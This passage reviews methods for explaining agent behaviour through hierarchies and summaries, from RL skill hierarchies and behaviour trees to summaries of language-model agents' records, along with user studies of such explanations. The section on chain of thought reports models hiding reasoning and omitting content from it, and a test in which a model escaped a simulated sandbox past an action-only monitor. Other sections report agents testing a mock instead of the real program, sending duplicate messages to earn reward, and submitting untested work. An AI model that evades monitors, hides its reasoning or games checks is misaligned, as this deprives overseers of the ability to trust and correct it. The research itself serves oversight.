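Researchers can also look for larger units in the records of agents that weren't designed to have them. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) does this for teams, with one level for the behaviour of the whole team and another for that of each member. This hierarchy divides the team into its members, and each unit covers an entire episode.

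The program MOHBA gives each episode one list of numbers for the group's behaviour and another for each agent's. A network learns to reproduce each agent's actions from that agent's list and the current situation. Training also penalises individual lists that are hard to predict from the group's list, which keeps the two kinds of list related. Episodes with similar lists form clusters, and researchers watch examples from each cluster to find out what the agents are doing.

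In one test, two agents earned rewards if both went to region A, or if one went to A and the other to B. They earned nothing if both went to B. Over 50 training runs, each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others. Of the four possible combinations, MOHBA found exactly the three that the agents had settled on. In another test, two teams had similar rewards but behaved differently, and the individual lists showed that one of the three agents did the same thing in both.

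The second level improved predictions of behaviour. On a task with three agents and three hills, the error in predicting actions was 1.3 with both levels and 6.9 with only the group's list. The clusters of episodes were about equally tight in both versions. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in the individual lists, since the comparison didn't control for the amount of information.

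Omidshafiei and colleagues checked MOHBA's clusters against human concepts using OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which hiders and seekers move boxes and ramps. People had labelled four stages of training: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. MOHBA received 100 episodes from each stage without the labels, and its clusters corresponded well to the stages. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a plot of the clusters, and people had already found these stages distinctive. MOHBA doesn't name its clusters, so readers still have to interpret them.

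### NEXUS: readable rules over neural skills

NEXUS, the system that Emunds and colleagues introduce, avoids overlapping skills by giving each one its own reward. A language model read each game's manual and proposed a short list of skills, a reward for each, and rules for choosing between them. The researchers then corrected the proposals, for example by setting thresholds and changing the order of the rules. The skills are neural networks that all learn from the same experience, so one skill can improve while another is in control.

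In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. NEXUS chooses its skill with four rules, in this order:

- If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
- Otherwise, fight.

A second version, which Emunds and colleagues call neuro-symbolic, uses rules only to decide which skills are allowed, and a neural network chooses among them. The table compares both versions with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose each movement directly.

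| Rules for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.6 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules limit the choice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The comparison is uneven, as Emunds and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out the neural skills. NUDGE's longer list specifies when to turn, aim and fire, while the rules in NEXUS select "fight" without specifying those actions. In the version with limited choice, the agent spent about 20% of its time rescuing divers and 7% surfacing, so for most of the game the top level shows only that it is fighting.

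The agent is also less readable than its two rules suggest, because the network chooses among the allowed skills. Fighting is always allowed, so the network decides whenever another skill is allowed too. Performance dropped notably when Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choices with random ones, which means the rules leave out much of how the agent decides.

The next table gives average results for Seaquest and Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to rescue her child. The PQN agent is an ordinary neural network without skills, and BlendRL switches between rules and a neural policy action by action. A figure above 100% presumably means the agent went on to another level.

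| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS, rules choose | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules limit the choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NEXUS, network chooses | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |

Readable top-level rules did not ruin performance. On Seaquest, agents with these rules scored higher than agents with either flat rules or a flat network. On Kangaroo, the flat rules did better than the NEXUS rules. Emunds and colleagues attribute the strength of the earlier rule-based systems partly to the large amount of game knowledge people had written into them. Scores also varied a lot between training runs.

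The published results on Crafter, a survival game with elements of Minecraft, are learning curves. NEXUS learned all five skills that the language model had proposed, while a flat network concentrated on some of them. When the researchers removed the need to drink water, every version of NEXUS kept or improved its performance.

A similar change to Seaquest removed all enemies, which should make the game easier. PQN's score fell to zero, and so did the score of the NEXUS version in which a network chooses freely. The score of the version with four rules rose to 9,417. Under those rules, an agent with no enemy nearby moves on to rescuing divers, so the readable layer evidently controls what the agent does.

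Nobody has yet tested whether people understand NEXUS better. Emunds and colleagues leave a user study for future work and argue from the counts that the rules fit within working memory. Four rules probably do, and their terms are familiar. But "oxygen is low" and "an enemy is close" depend on thresholds, and a reader who doesn't know them can't predict exactly when the submarine will surface or fight. The rules also require an accurate list of the objects on the screen, which the main experiments supplied directly. When the researchers added errors to this list only after training, every method did much worse on Seaquest.

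NEXUS also differs from the usual idea of a skill because it chooses a skill again at every step. It may choose "rescue a diver" for a single step and then switch to "fight", so a list of its active skills could be far more fragmented than the list of completed goals a person would give.

### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is another way to arrange conditions and skills, common in computer games and robotics. In 2025, researchers proposed behaviour trees as a match for the mental models that people form of an agent. At each step, the program starts at the top of the tree. One kind of node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still in progress. Another carries out its branches in sequence and stops if one fails. The ends of the branches are conditions and actions. A tree for the delivery robot could have three main branches:

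- If the battery is low, go to the charger.
- If the robot has the parcel, go to the drop-off, then put the parcel down.
- Go to the parcel, then pick it up.

This tree plausibly resembles human thinking. Kurby and Zacks found that people divide everyday activities where a goal or subgoal is completed, and each branch of the tree ends at such a point. An engineer could also add the detour as its own branch to keep the exception visible.

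However, each branch depends on the ones above it. "Go to the parcel" applies only if the battery isn't low and the robot has no parcel, but neither condition appears in the branch itself. NEXUS's ordered rules work the same way. Readers who start from the situation at hand, as players of the treasure-chest game seemed to do, may begin at a lower branch and miss the conditions above it. A prediction test could check whether this happens by giving one group a tree and another group the same rules with every condition written out.

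### Hierarchies built in and hierarchies fitted afterwards

NEXUS's hierarchy is built into the agent. Its four rules are the computation that selects actions such as "surface", so they explain those choices faithfully. The agent selects "surface" because oxygen is low or the submarine has a full load of divers, and an engineer who raises the oxygen threshold will make the submarine surface sooner.

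That guarantee does not cover the skills themselves. The name "rescue divers" and the reward used to train the skill reflect what the researchers wanted it to do, but training can fail. To check that the name is accurate, an engineer has to start the skill in many situations and count how often it reaches a diver.

Policy graphs, TripleTree and MOHBA fit a hierarchy to an agent that already exists, so they support only the claim that the hierarchy matches the agent's behaviour. Several hierarchies may fit equally well. Changing TripleTree's weights produces different trees for the same agent, and none of these trees has to match anything inside the agent. Editing a fitted tree doesn't change the agent. The great advantage of fitting is that it describes the agent someone actually has. A company that replaces its agent with a readable one gets an explanation of the replacement, which may behave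 differently.

Suppose an engineer rebuilds the delivery robot with two neural skills, "fetch" and "return", and a rule that selects one according to whether the robot has the parcel. The rule is short, familiar and perfectly faithful, but it doesn't show whether "return" still turns away at the centre. The engineer could find the detour by fitting a policy graph to that skill, and would then have to note it in the top-level description. A language-model agent that writes a plan before it acts can have the same problem, because its steps may not follow the plan.

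## Summarising the long records of language-model agents

The record of a language-model agent's work is already in words. It contains the agent's plans, reasoning, commands and messages, and everything it got back. It is also long and disorderly, because agents retry failed commands, open whole files and change their plans. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents such as Claude Code and Codex now work for hours or even days. People therefore tend to read a summary, often written by another language model.

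A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Gao and colleagues describe a team of agents fixing a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agents couldn't run Django's own tests because they couldn't find the file that starts them, so they wrote a small imitation of the faulty component and tested that instead, and the test passed. The summary "The agents wrote a fix and their test passed" would be true, but it would omit that they never tested the real program.

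### Layered summaries

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a language-model agent's behaviour changed while it was being trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. The researchers summarised 36 games from each of 50 training batches. Half the batches came from a run in which the agent improved, and half from one in which it didn't.

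A language model summarised the record of each game, with instructions to keep negotiations, strategic decisions and anything unusual. It then combined the 36 summaries from each batch into one. The table assumes that a token is about three-quarters of a word and that people read 250 words a minute.

| Layer | Documents | Tokens in each | Total tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 1,800 | 50,000 | 90 million | 4,500 hours |
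| Game summaries | 1,800 | 10,000 | 18 million | 900 hours |
| Batch summaries | 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 25 hours |

The text shrinks 180-fold, but the top layer would still take a person 25 hours to read. A stronger language model read it instead and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed during training.

Batch summaries average only 278 tokens per game, so they can easily omit rare events. Suppose a game summary has a 20% chance of mentioning a certain trick whenever the agent uses it. If the agent uses the trick in all 36 games, at least one summary will almost certainly mention it (1 − 0.8³⁶ = 99.97%). If the agent uses it in only one game, the chance is 20%, and the next layer of summarising must also keep the mention.

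For comparison, Yan and colleagues had a separate language model read the original records, and used a sparse autoencoder to tag the text with features of that model's activity. They looked for tags that became more or less common during training, and had a language model group related tags into broader hypotheses.

Three developers of the training environment judged whether they could easily apply each hypothesis to new examples and whether it was worth exploring. Next, a language model predicted which of two 250-token excerpts came from early in training and which came from late, both with and without the hypothesis. Finally, 32 people took a similar test on 18 of the hypotheses.

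| Source of hypotheses | Experts: easy to apply | Experts: worth exploring | Significantly helped a language model | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered summaries | 0.86 | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 0.83 | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.72 | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The experts liked the summariser's hypotheses best, but these helped least in both prediction tests. The one that helped people, that the agent increasingly turned against Germany, raised their accuracy by 41 percentage points. Plausibility (how convincing a representation looks) was again a poor guide to usefulness. The test put the summaries at a disadvantage, however, because evidence for a claim about strategy over a whole game may not appear in 250 tokens. Each hypothesis also received only about 15 responses, so the individual results are uncertain.

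A layered summary doesn't show what it has left out. Yan and colleagues found some omissions by comparing their summaries with the features from another method. These features picked up habits that the summaries largely missed, such as playing the part of an emperor. The features also showed that the agent had started sending duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward. The researchers then checked by hand and found that the agent was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends.

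An invented event is easier to catch, as long as someone asks for evidence. Yan and colleagues had a model find passages in the original records that illustrated the summariser's hypotheses. If nobody can find such a passage, the claim is suspect. But a passage shows only that something happened once, so checking a claim that it became more common requires counting how often it happened across the records.

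### A fixed vocabulary of behaviours

Free-form summaries may describe the same behaviour in different words, which makes the behaviour hard to count. Gao and colleagues therefore built Act-ONOMY, a fixed list of categories for what agents do. They started with categories from an existing theory of how language agents work, then used 565 sentences about agent behaviour from 20 research papers. A language model collected the sentences and suggested a category for each, and six researchers accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded its suggestions.

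The result has three levels, with 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories called leaves. The actions are grounding (exchanging information with people, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. The levels form a hierarchy of kinds, in which "plan verification step", for example, is a kind of evaluating. A program that applies the categories adds a hierarchy of parts by dividing the trajectory into phases. It divided one successful software repair into finding the bug, patching it, verifying the fix and submitting it.

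Categories are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who labelled 90 quotations from real trajectories chose the same action 86% of the time. They would have agreed about 24% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.62 / 0.76, or about 0.81. The next table compares this with agreement among three language models, measured with a version of kappa for more than two coders.

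| Level | Two people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.65 |

People agree well on the broad actions but poorly on the details. Two of the researchers agreed more closely on 20 sentences from papers, with 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions, but sentences in papers are tidier than an agent's record. At the lower levels, the three language models agree with each other much more than people do, though their figures cover only passages that all three labelled. The models may also share the same biases, so their agreement doesn't show that their labels are right. On a separate set of 36 quotations, agreement between a person and each model was only 0.27 to 0.33 for leaves.

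The most interesting findings are at the lower levels. In one failed repair, an agent said that it ought to test its changes, recognised that it couldn't, and submitted them anyway. The labels made this sequence easy to see. Gao and colleagues then checked 32 trajectories for cases where the agent recognised a limit and submitted its changes anyway. They found this in 4 of 16 failed repairs and 1 of 16 successful ones, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

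Every label comes with an exact quotation, so a text search will expose invented quotations, and a reader can judge whether real ones fit their labels. Omissions are harder to notice because unlabelled passages don't appear, so someone has to read a sample of them. Behaviour can also be missed if the vocabulary has no label for it. The program can propose new categories, but the existing ones come from papers, which may describe an agent's intended behaviour more than its actual behaviour. Gao and colleagues advise anyone deciding whether to release an agent to read the profiles alongside the trajectories, which remain the main evidence.

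### Behavioural traits of 80 models

Counts of labelled behaviours can also describe how a model tends to act. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published trajectories and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models doing 12 types of task. A language model labelled every step with Act-ONOMY's categories. The researchers used the labels to calculate 211 features, such as the share of planning and how often planning followed evaluation. Another 107 features described the agent's wording.

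A raw comparison would be unfair, because some tasks require more planning than others. So do some harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted this equation for each feature:

value = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

The researchers then subtracted the task and harness effects. Suppose planning makes up 20% of behaviour on average, software tasks add 6 points and one harness adds 5. A model that plans 33% of the time on software tasks in that harness has an adjusted figure of 22%, slightly above average. The equation includes a model effect because, without it, a harness used mostly by one model that plans a lot would appear to cause that model's planning. The researchers also dropped harnesses that had run only one model. The correction assumes that effects add up, so it can't fully remove a harness's influence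 if the harness changes some models more than others.

Each feature then had to be stable across runs of the same task (179 of the 318 passed), rank models similarly on different tasks (118 remained), and differ enough between models (79 remained). Factor analysis, which looks for features that rise and fall together, reduced these to six traits. A "planful" model keeps stating what it will do next, and a "deliberate" one analyses its observations before acting. The other four traits, "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist", concern wording.

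The traits are compact and have familiar names, but they describe a model much better than they describe any one of its runs. For the share of planning, differences between models account for only 24% of the variation left after the correction. The rest is variation between runs of the same model, so a reader who knows that a model tends to plan a lot still knows little about what it did in a particular run.

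The trait names also depend on labels of doubtful accuracy. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, overall agreement with the model was low (kappa = 0.30). The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11, and the model missed all 13 steps in which the person saw the agent using its memory. A consistent labelling error can still produce a stable trait, but the trait may have the wrong name. Relabelling by hand can reveal this kind of error, which checks of statistical stability would miss.

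Asking the models about themselves is no substitute for summarising their records. Zhao and colleagues compared the traits with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. None of the matched pairs, such as "energetic" and extraversion, correlated significantly, and the largest correlation, 0.20, was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

### Finite-state models

To understand how an agent gets from start to finish, people need to know the order of its steps. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues (2026) summarise many runs of a task as a Markov chain, a diagram of states in which each arrow gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The chain resembles a policy graph, but the program has to work out the states from text. The researchers applied this method to an agent's records of 12 computer-security tasks, with 20 runs of each.

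A language model first reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it labels the action and the result at every step, which reduces each run to a short sequence of labels.

An algorithm called Alergia turns these sequences into a chain. It arranges them as a tree, in which runs share a branch until they differ, and then merges points that have similar futures. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and every step the robot takes across the floor has the label "walk, clear floor". Some of these steps lead to picking up a parcel, and others to putting one down. Given enough runs, Alergia keeps the two kinds of step separate, so the chain shows whether the robot has the parcel even though the label doesn't. But the detour at the centre has the same label, so nothing in the chain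 marks it as a step in the wrong direction.

How different two futures must be depends on the amount of data. In Alergia's standard test, two points count as alike if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½·ln(2/α))·(1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many times runs reached each point, f₁ and f₂ are how many of those times they continued in a particular way, and α sets how strict the test is. If α is 0.05 and runs reached each point ten times, the limit is 0.86. The algorithm would then merge the points even if 90% of runs continued in that way from one and 10% from the other. With 100 visits to each point, the limit falls to 0.27, so twenty runs per task is a small sample.

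A finished chain can show patterns that no single run reveals. In one task, the agent used a decisive discovery immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. But chains can be large, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues simplified them. They reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success, and another from 41 to 7 by keeping the most likely arrows and merging states that the agent could move between in both directions. They warn that this can hide important steps. In the second chain, a step that mattered for success ended up inside a merged group of 11 states. Keeping only successful paths also removes the failures and loops that someone looking for a fault would want to see.

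Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how well the chains fit runs that the algorithm hasn't seen, and they leave user studies for later. They do show that the chains contain useful information about the tasks. A small language model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts when given suggestions from a chain one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without them. This improvement isn't evidence that the chains describe the original agent accurately, since good advice can differ from what the agent usually did.

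An engineer could easily measure the fit by building the chain from 15 runs and tracing the other five through it. Any step with no matching arrow would be missing from the chain. Merging can also create paths that no run followed, because it allows the start of one run to join the end of another, so the engineer should check whether a real run followed each important path. Neither check can detect a wrong label, so the engineer would also need to compare the labels with the original text. ATLAS helps with this comparison by storing the commands that each action label most often stood for.

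### The agent's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, step by step in ordinary words before they act. People can read this text as an explanation, but it is not guaranteed to be a true or complete account of the model's computation. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though it called the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

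The rest of the record can confirm some of what an agent writes. If it writes "I ran the tests", the list of commands shows whether it did. If it writes "I chose this file because the error message mentioned it", the record can show that the message mentioned the file, but not that the agent chose the file for that reason.

Models are also becoming better able to do without written reasoning. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that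 some are weakening faster than expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A short, harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model did little thinking.

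Any summary based on an agent's text leaves out analysis the model did without writing it down. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models tended to be less "deliberate" (r = −0.24), and suggested that training now rewards terse work. But their measure counts only written analysis, so it would also fall if newer models did the same analysis and wrote less of it down.

Models are getting better at controlling what they write, too. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave out content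 this way in normal use.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that better basic text prediction and some design changes improve a model's unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

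Reading only the actions, without the reasoning, isn't a safe alternative. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards switched off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

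A tester can check a stated reason more directly by returning the agent to the point where it gave the reason, editing the sentence that states it, and seeing whether the next action changes. If the action changes, the sentence had some influence. If it doesn't, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have had other reasons for the same action, including some it never wrote down.

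## Whether hierarchical explanations help people in experiments

If the argument for hierarchical descriptions is right, people should understand an agent better after reading one than after reading a flat description of the same length. Few experiments have tested this directly. Some measured which explanation people preferred, others how well people felt they understood the agent, and others whether people could predict the agent's behavior or do a task better. Only better predictions or task results would support the argument.

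### Preference without better prediction

Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *HiBRIDGE*. They built a robot that takes part in group conversations. Each time it speaks, it chooses whom to address (one person or everyone) and what kind of remark to make (a question, statement, acknowledgement, follow-up or answer), which gives ten combinations. A flat neural network chooses among all ten at once, while a hierarchical network decides in steps. For example, it may choose whom to address, then whether to start a new topic or respond to the current one, and finally the kind of remark.

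The researchers fitted decision trees to copy the networks' choices, one tree for the flat network and one for each step of the hierarchical network. A language model then turned the conditions along the relevant paths into plain English. For both versions, the researchers told it to use a fixed number of words, mention at most two features, avoid the network's internal labels and include two headings, one for whom the robot addressed and one for what it said.

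Twenty people recruited online watched 14 clips of the robot talking with two people in an imaginary shopping centre. They first rated explanations of six clips, three from each version. Four more clips stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants used an explanation with the answer masked to predict whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. For the last four clips, they made the same predictions without an explanation, then saw both versions of the explanation side by side and chose the one that better matched the robot's behaviour.

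| Outcome | Hierarchical | Flat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen in 80 comparisons | 45 | 23 | yes (p = 0.014) |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.59 | 3.34 | no |
| Clarity, usefulness and coherence, out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.18 | no |
| Accuracy of predictions | similar | similar | no |

In the other 12 comparisons, participants accepted both explanations in 7 and neither in 5. Predictions were about as accurate with no explanation as with either version.

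In their abstract, Nigro and colleagues write that people preferred the hierarchical explanations and rated them "more helpful for understanding robot behaviour". The results support the preference, but the ratings were only slightly higher, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also leave the prediction result out of the abstract, although they report it in the paper and acknowledge that the benefits of hierarchy were not uniform.

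The prediction test was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Twenty people each made two predictions with each version, or 40 predictions per version. Even if they had been right 50% of the time with the flat version and 70% with the hierarchical one, the difference would have fallen just short of significance in a standard test that treats the answers as independent. The comparison with no explanation was also imperfect, because participants had read six explanations before they made any predictions without one.

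Fixing the length rules out the possibility that people preferred one version because it told them more. But it also removes much of what a hierarchy is supposed to offer, since readers of both versions saw two short paragraphs, with no levels to open and no choice of detail. The experiment therefore tested whether a hierarchical network is a better source for a short text, not whether people benefit from reading in levels.

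The published examples suggest another reason for the preference. Both texts explain why the robot asked everyone a follow-up question, and they are similar in length. The hierarchical paths contain 19 conditions and the flat path contains 7, so the language model had more conditions to choose from when picking convincing reasons. The two versions also describe different networks, and people may have preferred one network's reasons.

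In a separate study, 12 people talked with the robot in pairs, once under each network. They rated the robot's behaviour slightly higher under the hierarchical network on all six questions, but none of the differences was significant. The study did not test explanations of that behaviour.

### Fewer explanations for a trapped office worker

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, report much larger benefits, and their explanations did have levels. Participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake. A robot guided them out by a route that made sense only if they knew what had changed. It could give a general explanation, such as a power cut, or a more detailed one, such as that the lift was out of order and a door had locked. It started with the general explanation and gave the details only when the person still couldn't see why its plan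 differed from the one they expected.

After each explanation, participants gave the next action in the plan and wrote down what they thought the robot intended. The researchers had inserted a few random actions, and participants also marked any actions that seemed wrong. The researchers kept 54 of the 68 people they recruited online. They compared the layered method with two earlier ones, which gave only detailed explanations. One spread the explanations out over the plan, and the other arranged them in an order that people found easier to follow.

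| Result | Layered | Spread out | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Actions marked as questionable (3 of 36 really were) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Average number of explanations | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Participants also rated mental demand and time pressure lowest for the layered explanations on the NASA workload questionnaire, and the differences between methods were significant.

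The accuracy figure is hard to interpret. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe it as the share of human responses that their method matched (51 of 54) and use it to argue that the method had learned how much detail people want. It seems to measure how well the method predicted people's responses rather than how well people understood the robot. The number of actions people questioned is better evidence of understanding, because people who understand a plan shouldn't object to its sensible steps, but an average near three doesn't prove that they questioned the right three actions.

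People in the layered condition also received fewer than half as many explanations, which by itself could have reduced their workload. This reduction is arguably a benefit of the hierarchy, since a hierarchy saves words by merging several facts under one cause. To test whether the levels helped as well, the experiment would have needed a flat summary with about four explanations. The top-level units were also unusually good. Most people already know that a power cut stops lifts, whereas the arbitrary named groups in the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues slowed readers down.

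### Hierarchies of words and image patches

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, use hierarchies to explain single decisions by classifiers. They start with individual words or image patches and join them into larger groups, scoring each group's effect on the prediction. In "not very good", for example, "very good" gets a strongly positive score, but the whole phrase gets a negative one. A list of scores for single words would not show this reversal.

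Eleven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning tried to identify the more accurate of two classifiers, one intact and one with some of its weights scrambled. For sentences from film reviews, they did better with the hierarchy than with two other methods, but not significantly better than with the scoring method on which the hierarchy is built. The comparison with that scoring method is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the hierarchy. For photographs, students did better than chance only with the hierarchy, but its lead over the other methods was not significant (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15). For handwritten digits, they did about as well with the hierarchy as with the other methods.

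The hierarchy had a clearer effect on the students' trust. They ranked it above all three alternatives for both sentences and photographs (p < 0.005). However, Singh and colleagues used only correct predictions in this test, so they couldn't tell whether the hierarchy would also make people trust wrong ones.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, a method that builds explanations from the top down. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the parts interact least. Nine people guessed whether a classifier had judged each of 100 film reviews positive or negative, based on the word or phrase an explanation method had ranked highest. Their guesses matched the classifier 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with the method of Singh and colleagues.

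Nigro and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason to expect people to find hierarchical explanations easier to interpret, but the participants saw only a single phrase, not a hierarchy. The phrase had at most five words because longer ones would have been awkward to read. Of the eight methods tested, one hierarchical method came first and the other seventh, so the choice of phrase evidently mattered more than whether it came from a hierarchy. Participants could also read the full review. Since the classifier judged 87% of reviews correctly, someone who ignored the phrase and judged the review correctly would have scored nearly as well as people did with HEDGE.

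### Explanations of agents in games and rescue tasks

In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) tried replacing recordings of Atari games with a few pictures, because watching an agent play takes a long time. Their program groups similar moments that are close in time, then shows one typical image for each group. Nine people with a computing background but no expertise in reinforcement learning watched an animation of an agent playing, then picked the matching trajectory out of six, using either full animations or the pictures.

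Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly in any of the five games. Most participants still said the tool was more useful than watching animations. Takagi and colleagues take the similar accuracy as a sign that the pictures keep the important information. Doing equally well with less to watch would be an advantage, but nine answers per game and version are too few to establish that the two versions are equivalent. One participant had to "make a mental leap" to see what the clusters represented, because so many frames were missing. The program had formed the clusters without any check that a person would recognise each one as a stage of the game.

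Familiar units are not enough to improve teamwork either. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) asked 38 people to play the cooking game Overcooked with a hierarchical agent. Its top level chose among 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup. Some participants read or heard messages about these choices, and others received none. The messages had no significant effect on performance over four sessions, although people who received them tended to improve faster. Participants who heard the messages felt a weaker bond with the agent, an effect that did not appear with written messages.

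The messages correctly reported the agent's choices, but they could soon be out of date because the agent, like NEXUS, chose again at every step. The participants were also mostly experienced gamers, who may have needed little help. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues in which novices did better with short status messages but not with a full decision tree, while experts did worse with explanations. Participants rated explainable agents more highly whether or not their own performance improved.

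Some recent explanations have helped people predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to an agent and had a language model explain the path through the tree for one decision, much as Nigro and colleagues did. Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations than without any, and found them as helpful as a human expert's. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people answered more questions correctly with its explanations than with a baseline, and rated them more highly even though they were more complex. Neither study compared a layered explanation with a flat one containing the same facts.

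### Why people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict

Nigro and colleagues suggest that their participants had too little time to learn the robot's habits. The clips lasted 30 to 50 seconds each, so people watched about nine minutes of behaviour in total, and judging by the treasure-chest game, people learn two-level policies slowly. But in the prediction task, each explanation was about the same decision that participants had to predict, so a good explanation should have helped even if they had never seen the robot before.

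The robot's behaviour was also hard to predict, because several remarks can be reasonable at the same point in a conversation. In recordings from a similar setting, the best network's first choice matched the robot's action only 64% of the time, while its top three choices included that action 81% of the time. People may do better if an explanation distinguishes what is certain from what isn't. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* attributes the improvement in its study to this distinction.

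A more basic problem is that the explanations may have lacked the information needed to make a prediction. In the published hierarchical example, one reason given for addressing everyone is that the participant on the right had been receiving more attention than usual. With the answer masked, a reader could just as easily conclude that the robot would turn to the person on the left. The sentence makes sense once the choice is known, but it omits the rule connecting the attention to the choice. The flat example has a different fault. It mentions that the conversation had not become repetitive, although no condition in the path measured repetition.

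Explanations like these can make people feel that they understand a system when they don't. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people said they were satisfied with placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but give no useful information. Testing people's performance was a better way to identify the explanations they could use. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that five ratings of an explanation correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with how accurately people predicted the system (at most 0.24). The ratings seem to measure one general impression.

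Fluent wording may add to that impression. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting explanations to be more fluent did not necessarily make a model's answers easier to predict. Among explanations that pointed to evidence in a text, those that identified whole sentences helped most. The predictor was a language model, so these results are only indirect evidence about people.

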